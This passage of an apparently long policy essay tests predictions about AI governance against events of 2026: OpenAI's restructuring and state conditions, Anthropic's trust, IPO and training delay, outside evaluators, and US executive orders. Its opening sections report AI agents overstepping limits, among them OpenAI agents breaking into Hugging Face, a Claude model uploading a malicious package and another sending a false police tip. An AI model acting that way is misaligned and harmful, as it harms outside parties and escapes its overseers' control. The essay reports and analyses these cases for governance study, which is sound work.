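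OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had begun to contain the attack before the two companies' teams made contact. Wijk and colleagues also mention, but did not investigate, earlier incidents during training. If OpenAI knew about those incidents before July, the case that it took too little care is much stronger.

### Incidents at other companies

The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software.

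In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one case, which Fortune covered, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police said it was unacceptable that Anthropic took two months to find and report the mistake. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes realistic testing harder.

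If every large company has such incidents, careless management at one company is unlikely to be the cause. Competition could be making all of them hurry. Another possible cause is that nobody yet knows how to contain these agents reliably, although a company that knew this and cared enough about outsiders would test more slowly.

A count of incidents has the same weakness as the compliance scores. A company that never searched its records would appear safer than Anthropic, which searched its own and published what it found.

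### Evaluators inside the companies

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers did not examine OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack.

Anthropic has since gone further. In September 2026 it promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). In October it announced that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay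 publication.

Giving this kind of access costs a company little money but could embarrass it. Anthropic offered it on its own and without a legal requirement, which is modest evidence against the underprovision prediction. OpenAI acted after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), so its decision was less clearly its own initiative. Either company may also have acted out of self-interest, because a company that is more careful than outsiders believe benefits from having a credible witness.

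The evaluators' more important effect may be to make mutual restraint easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, companies find such restraint harder when they can hide what they have built. Evaluators who see unreleased models could reduce that problem, but only if every serious competitor gives them access and the evaluators can tell rivals enough to reassure them.

### Anthropic's delays

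On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company would not use that model in research to make future models more capable.

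No law required these steps. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In July, the Future of Life Institute had observed that AI companies endorsed a pause only on the condition that rivals stopped at the same time, and that none would commit to going first. Four months later, Anthropic was the first to slow down, though only by a few weeks.

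Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run may have a very small effect on AI progress. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The effect is shorter than the delay itself because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thought the estimate was slightly too low.

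The 14-day wait could matter more, because it repeats with each new model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, the group expected the full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later, and that of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it used the same group's model, so it is not an independent check.

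A simpler calculation in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gives a longer delay. It assumes six more generations of Claude, each with a 14-day wait, for a total of 12 weeks. The models produce shorter delays because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Even so, Häggström considered the offer hopelessly inadequate, and compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

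These estimates measure how much the restraint helps, but the underprovision prediction depends more on how much Anthropic was willing to give up for it, and a company can give up a lot for a precaution that achieves little.

The cost of the training delay is hard to judge. Anthropic's existing products stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They had begun trading 11 days earlier, after Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. If investors had expected the delay to be very costly, the price should have fallen. But one morning's trading is a noisy measure, and rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over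 the weekend.

The halt to general releases is probably more expensive, because a company earns less from a finished model while the public cannot use it. Moving staff may be more expensive still. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, off the teams that build its models.

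Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not.

Anthropic also had selfish reasons to slow down. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and a coalition had just published a statement saying Anthropic was not a safe AI company. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. Amodei says that responsible practices attract recruits, and that rivals copy those practices once they hear they are losing candidates. To the extent that restraint attracts scarce researchers, it benefits the company, so even one indifferent to outsiders would choose some restraint.

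The November measures are therefore weak evidence against the underprovision prediction. For example, suppose a company in Anthropic's position would take such steps 40% of the time if the theory behind the prediction is true, and 60% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then two-thirds, and someone who gave the theory a 50% chance beforehand should lower that to 40%.

### Restraint by a company with a lead

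In the 2013 model of an AI race, the leader can use its lead to improve safety and still win. Anthropic was in roughly that position. In September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown, Karpf (2026) remarked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race.

In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, losing the full six weeks would halve its lead. If Lifland's estimate is right, the delay would shorten the lead by only a few days. Anthropic would still be ahead in either case, so the delay is weak evidence of what the company would do if it were behind.

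Amodei argues that being ahead helps safety, because the leading company has more influence over whether others adopt better practices, but concedes that it also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race too.

There is little evidence that the other companies showed restraint when they lacked a lead. OpenAI accepted slower research in July only after its agents had broken into another company. That same month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The employees chose to sign and may not be typical, but they have firsthand knowledge of that pressure.

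Anthropic's decision in January will be a better test. Nolan reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Extending it after a rival had caught up would be strong evidence against the erosion prediction. Resuming on time would be much less informative, because the safety work might be finished. In April 2026, Mowshowitz forecast that Anthropic would not make a long pause that hurt it significantly. That forecast has held so far, because the delay is short and the company's shares rose on the news.

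## Corporate filings and court records on nonprofit control

Who can dismiss a company's managers partly determines whether it holds back a model that its investors want released. Charters, share filings and signed agreements with regulators record who has that power, and a company that misstates it in them risks a lawsuit. These documents are therefore good evidence on the investor-control prediction, which is that the need for outside capital will weaken nonprofit or mission-based control. OpenAI's documents are the most informative because its structure has changed so much.

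### OpenAI from charity to recapitalization

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to finance that mission. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary's management, and investors accepted a cap on their profits. Under a cap of 100 times the investment, for example, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the company, reports that OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

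On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. An employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors brought him back four days later (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had formal authority to dismiss him, and investors had no vote. But Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and if the staff had left, the board would have had very little to control.

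The episode fits the investor-control prediction imperfectly. An independent review later found a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, so the dispute was not simply between safety and profit. Many employees owned equity, but they may also have wanted Altman back for reasons unrelated to money.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. In spring 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

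OpenAI retreated on 5 May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation but the profit caps would be removed. On 28 October it completed what it called a recapitalization, in which old ownership rights were exchanged for ordinary shares. The table draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| Right | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
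|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing the business's directors | Nonprofit's board controls management itself | Shareholders | Nonprofit alone |
| Removing them | Nonprofit's board controls management itself | Shareholders | Nonprofit, or a two-thirds vote of shareholders |
| Halting a release | Nonprofit's board | The business | The business, or the nonprofit's safety committee |
| Whose interests come first on safety | The mission's | Nobody's; directors balance mission and shareholders | The mission's |
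| Whose interests come first on other matters | The mission's | Nobody's; directors balance them | Nobody's; directors balance them |
| Profits above the cap | Go to the nonprofit | No cap | No cap |
| Governing AGI | Nonprofit | The business | The business, subject to the safety committee |
| Nonprofit's share | About 2%, plus profits above the cap | Reportedly worth $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

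Microsoft came out of the recapitalization with 27%, and other investors and employees with the remaining 47%.

The nonprofit's stake rose from 2% to 26%, but it gave up its right to everything earned above the caps on investors' returns. It would therefore receive more than before in ordinary outcomes and much less in the extreme ones the caps were meant for. OpenAI has never fully disclosed the caps, so the figures here assume that all investors together could receive at most $1 trillion. If the business eventually earned $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $20 billion under the old arrangement and would receive $260 billion under the new one. If the business earned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $9 trillion under the old arrangement and would receive $2.6 trillion under the new one.

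The right to more shares partly makes up for this. It takes effect if the value of OpenAI's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. From the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a tenfold rise would value the company at roughly $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would then receive. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when it should be deciding whether to stop a release.

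### What California and Delaware obtained

Delaware and California had influence over the restructuring because OpenAI was a charity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is all of humanity. She opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have gone to court to block the transaction, but each agreed not to object in return for a list of conditions.

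Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance stockholders' financial interests with the company's public benefit and the interests of others it affects. The most important condition in the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) makes an exception for safety and security issues, on which directors may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". A director would break this rule by voting to release a dangerous model because delay would cost $2 billion, but not by voting to raise prices to earn the same amount.

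The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements when a rival is careless, but the committee can refuse to accept the change. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's, though he can attend all the corporation's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

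Other terms protect these powers from later changes. The corporation needs the nonprofit's written approval to alter its mission, sell its main assets or create new shares with the right to vote for directors. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or mission. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and the corporation must report publicly on its mission at least once a year.

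The memorandum's first term commits OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California, where, according to the preamble, the company supports thousands of jobs. Because this term has nothing to do with safety, it slightly supports the drift prediction, that officials will pursue goals of their own. It would be strong evidence only if California had given up safety terms to get it, and nothing in the memorandum suggests that it did.

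The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the May retreat to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. A press release is weak evidence of its own office's influence, and OpenAI faced other pressures. Former employees and advocacy groups campaigned against the plan, and the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. OpenAI might therefore have kept some nonprofit control to protect itself. That motive does not explain the rule on safety decisions or the committee's power to halt a release, since neither helps prevent a takeover.

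The two officials probably did change the result, which counts against any claim that governments always handle AI badly. But they were enforcing old charity laws, which would not give them the same power over a company that had never been a charity. The bargain also resembles the compromise in Peltzman's model of regulation, where a politician gives each side part of what it wants. Investors got uncapped profits and a company that could list its shares, and the public got a rule that safety decisions must consider only the mission.

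### Whether the conditions can be enforced

Critics reply that the conditions may mean little in practice. When the deal closed, every director except Kolter sat on both the nonprofit's and the corporation's boards. Those directors must consider shareholders when acting for the corporation, but only humanity when acting for the nonprofit. The states required annual training on this conflict and, by late October 2026, a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Two such directors would still be a small minority if the rest came to think mainly as company directors.

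The wording also leaves gaps. A non-public document from September 2024 defines some of the safety committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how far that authority extends. The mission-only rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where profit and safety could also conflict. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The states made the corporation adopt that charter as its principles, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation, so it may not be legally binding. The nonprofit's board can also give up the special shares that give the nonprofit its right to appoint directors.

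OpenAI's shareholders can also remove directors, but this power is limited. With the stakes held in October 2025, removing a director over the nonprofit's opposition would take about 90% of all the other shares, including Microsoft's. That percentage will fall if OpenAI issues more shares and dilutes the nonprofit's stake. If the stake fell to 10%, for example, about 74% of the other shares would be enough. Shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, and the nonprofit chooses the replacements.

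The states' enforcement powers are uneven. The memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. But the memorandum sets no fines, and its 21-day notice period does not include a power of veto. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine a change of control, but the memorandum does not provide for a similar review of a decision to release a model. An attorney general who suspected that the committee had approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons would have to prove it in court, probably after the release.

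Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", and California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore credible, although it is much easier to sue over a public accident than over a private judgement.

The break-in is also the best available test of the committee, which oversees safety in both the development and release of models. The committee had held its new position for eight months when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents without watching them closely, which suggests that it did not check internal testing closely. Not For Private Gain had warned in 2025 that part-time directors could not supervise a company of thousands without their own full-time staff. OpenAI later tightened its controls even though this slowed its research, which is how the mission-only rule should work. But the memorandum does not require OpenAI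 to disclose whether the committee or management made such a decision, so the controls are weak evidence that the nonprofit used its power.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board after three years and sued it in 2024, alleging that it had broken a commitment to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI and Altman denied that anyone had made such a promise. Musk wanted the court to undo the conversion and redirect $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

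After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours on 18 May 2026 and unanimously found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. Musk's lawyers reserved the right to appeal, IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* reported.

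The verdict gives almost no evidence for or against the investor-control prediction, because a court can dismiss a late claim whether or not it has merit. It also left open a question raised in The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, which is whether a donor to a nonprofit AI company may challenge its conversion at all. Until a court answers that question, the two attorneys general are the most reliable protectors of OpenAI's charitable purpose. A victory for Musk might not have helped them, because undoing the restructuring would have put California's safety conditions in doubt.

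The University of Western Australia essay *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the nonprofit now controls the corporation in form but that OpenAI is in practice "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". That description fits most of the company's decisions, but it understates the importance of the safety committee, which has a power that no ordinary shareholder has, whether or not the committee uses it.

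### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic was never a charity and relies instead on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trust would over time gain the power to elect a majority of the board. By 2026 the trust could choose four of the seven directors.

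Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has rarely had a working majority on the company's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, traces who chose each director. The fourth director chosen by the trust, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, joined in April 2026, but Jay Kreps, another of the trust's choices, resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. Kreps's seat was still empty in late October. No investor caused the vacancy, and the trustees could have restored their majority by filling it.

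Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 changed who elects the other three directors. Previously, ordinary shareholders elected two and preferred shareholders, mainly outside investors, elected one. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single new share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no right to profits. Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9%, so the founders can elect all three directors.

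The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they would keep this vote even if they gave away 98%. A majority of the founders decides how the share votes. If they cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportion as the public's. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so if only three were left, two people could decide most shareholder votes.

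The trust has less control over its fourth board seat than over the other three. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting, says that when the trust fills this designated seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees. Without that seat, the trust and the founders would have three directors each. Mowshowitz (2026) probably had this partly in mind when he concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

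The trust has no expiry date, but its terms can change. Converting its special share into an ordinary one requires the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Any way of dismantling the trust without its consent would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* presumed that the agreement lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If so, the founders' new share could also affect that decision, depending on how the agreement counts votes.

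Accounts of the trust's other powers differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be right, because the trust receives advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but to prevent them it would have to rely on the directors it chose.

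Anthropic's directors have more legal freedom than OpenAI's to favour profit on safety questions, because no rule requires them to consider only the company's mission when deciding those questions. No attorney general had the opportunity to request such a rule for Anthropic.

### Two companies and two kinds of limit

The prediction fit events at OpenAI well. The nonprofit lost its control of management, its claim on profits above the caps and its right to govern AGI while the company was trying to raise very large sums. The nonprofit kept a safety veto, mainly because two states insisted on it.

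Anthropic's investors received little formal power for their money. The company's public offering and a concurrent private sale raised about $117 billion after expenses, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of the company afterward, in shares without general voting rights. Outside investors lost the one board seat they had been able to fill, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its four. This is fairly strong evidence against the assumption that investors can always demand influence in return for their money.

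Anthropic's plan to give its seven co-founders voting control is weaker evidence that a mission protects a company from investors, because founders in many industries keep control in the same way. Lichtenberg cites a count showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Investors who expect a company to grow quickly often accept less voting power. Anthropic also asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

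OpenAI capped its investors' profits, which Anthropic never did. Both versions of OpenAI's restructuring abolished the caps, while nonprofit control survived in part. Investors may therefore weaken limits on their returns more reliably than limits on their votes. Two companies are far too few to establish this, but it fits investors' main goal, which is to earn returns.

Investors can also have influence without votes. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing power and infrastructure, with about $71 billion due within a year. The money from the offering comfortably covers that year but only about 13% of the total. Several companies that bought its shares also supply its chips or computing capacity, under contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used those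 rights to press Anthropic on policy. The rights would matter most if revenue fell short. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) therefore suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

xAI, Musk's AI company, moved away from a mission-based legal form most easily. It began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up the status by May 2024, the year Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. SpaceX, another Musk company, has since absorbed xAI. Because Musk controlled xAI, the case is better evidence that a founder can drop a stated mission than that outside investors will force a company to drop one.

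### Conduct that filings do not record

Filings show who may vote, but not who threatened to resign or which proposal a director quietly dropped. Anyone reading OpenAI's documents in early November 2023 would have wrongly concluded that its board could dismiss the chief executive and keep him out. Filings can also hide good conduct. If a safety committee persuades managers to postpone a release without having to order them to, it may be working very well even though its veto appears unused.

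Companies also write share filings to reassure investors and protect themselves from lawsuits. In October 2026, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as a sign that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did, though he suspected the company was understating its willingness to pay for safety. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals. The filing described in detail who had the power to make such decisions, but it was a poor guide to the company's conduct.

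Trials can fill some of these gaps, because courts can compel testimony and the production of private messages. The Musk trial revealed more about OpenAI's beginnings and how its founders fell out. But it took place more than ten years after the founding. Musk's claims failed because he filed them too late, and the same time limit will keep many other boardroom disputes from reaching a jury.

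## The US federal record: orders, reversals and renamed institutes

The reversal prediction is that politicians will undo or rename safety policy when political control or short-term interest changes. The US federal government is a good place to test it because the presidency changed hands in January 2025. Presidents sign and date their orders, which are clear evidence of what they told agencies and companies to do but weaker evidence of what anyone then did. Most of what the public knows about the staff, money and daily work of the government's AI testers comes from press reports.

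### Biden's reporting duty

Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or planning to, had to report to the Commerce Department on its training plans, its protection of the model's weights against theft, and the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

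The order did not let the government stop a company from releasing a model. A company could have reported that its model helped novices make a biological weapon and released the model the next day without breaking the order. Most of the text instructed federal agencies. In its copy of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, AGORA classifies it as applying mainly to government.

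The Commerce Department began demanding reports in early 2024. That September it proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but it did not finish the rule before Biden left office.

### Revocation first, review afterwards

Donald Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. The revoking order, Executive Order 14148, cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and gave no reason specific to AI.

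Three days later, in Order 14179, Trump told his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order (text reproduced by CustomsMobile). The administration had therefore revoked Biden's order before studying its effects, which counts against the explanation that it did so after learning from experience. Trump later credited Order 14179 with the revocation itself, writing in Order 14365, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that it had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, correctly attributes the revocation to the earlier order.

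With Biden's order revoked, no federal rule required frontier developers to give the government safety test results for unreleased models. The administration's next steps mostly removed other constraints. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a July 2025 action plan that called for removing "onerous regulations". In the same month, Trump barred federal agencies from using AI models with ideological biases. In December 2025, Order 14365 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. By then, California had written Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations into SB 53, the kind of law that the order put at risk.

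### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that appeared able to find security flaws in much of the world's software. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. Trump was due to sign an AI order on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled the event because he thought the text might endanger America's lead over China. He signed Order 14409 on 2 June without a ceremony, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it.

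*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several departments to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which could include operators of critical infrastructure.

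The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could comply with the order by giving officials a model one day before its partners receive it. But the period ends when the partners get the model, and the public may get it later, so officials could have more than a month before a general release.

The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or advance approval. This limits officials' powers under that section but not under other laws, which the government used to make Anthropic suspend access to a model.

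An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both accounts can be right if the number of days was one of the few changes, or if the 90 days came from a still earlier draft. The cut to 30 days probably matters less than it appears to, because the order covers only hacking, which testers can measure largely with automated exercises. Thirty days would be far too short for biological weapons, where laboratory studies are much slower.

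| Subject | Under Order 14110 | January 2025 to June 2026 | Under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting training plans | Compulsory above 10²⁶ operations | No duty | No duty |
| Reporting safety test results | Compulsory above 10²⁶ operations | No duty | No duty |
| Government access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, for up to 30 days |
| How a model qualifies | Computing power; public threshold | No threshold | Hacking ability; classified threshold |
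| Main dangers | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons; loss of human control | National security risks | Cyberattacks |
| Licence to release | None | None | None; the order creates no power to require one |

Access to unreleased models was voluntary under Biden too, based on agreements that NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, had made with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out other frontier companies and did not require anyone to publish the results. The federal government did lose compulsory reporting in January 2025, and Order 14409 did not restore it.

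The order also provided no new money for the clearinghouse it set up to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Treasury, which leads that work, had not specifically requested funds for it in the 2027 budget. The White House wanted to keep the order's scope narrow. It said it was not overseeing all new models, because "government overreach" on that scale would chill free speech and innovation.

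### A testing framework without a public text

Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had still not published it in September.

Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable, because a company that knew the questions could train a model to pass or fail them. Secrecy about who may become a trusted partner is harder to justify. Early access to a powerful model is valuable to a bank or a security company, and without public criteria nobody can tell whether the government chose its partners on merit. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that NIST publish such criteria. It also objected that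 the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It suggested giving the assessments instead to federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from AI developers.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly approved of the order but told O'Brien that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. His concern matches the coercion prediction that officials will use powers over AI companies for ends other than safety, but the framework's secrecy makes it hard to check whether they do.

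### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and signed an order directing federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". He also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its frontier models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outsider should also assess it. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

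On paper, the accord's outside assessment goes further than Biden's order, which relied on companies to test their own models. But the assessment reports go to the company's board, whereas test results under Biden's order went to the government. The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

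*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. A rule fits the capture prediction well when a company it covers drafts it and no one enforces it. In Stigler's examples, however, established firms used the state to keep competitors out, whereas the accord does not obstruct new companies.

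The administration then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the appointments on 4 October. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force's first action was prompted by an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. By mid-October the force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

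The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on the first dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors' findings have no deadline, so a company could meet every date before an auditor had examined any models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had outside evaluators by December, so the other four probably have more to do to meet the hiring deadline.

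### One testing body, three names

The Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of NIST. Congress never established it by law, so a later commerce secretary could change it without asking Congress. Howard Lutnick did so in June 2025, turning it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page calls the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". By 12 October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

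| | AI Safety Institute, from November 2023 | CAISI, from June 2025 | CAISSI, by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Test advanced models; write safety guidance | Test for national security risks; assess foreign models; oppose burdensome foreign rules | Evaluate models' safety and capabilities; take part in the June framework |
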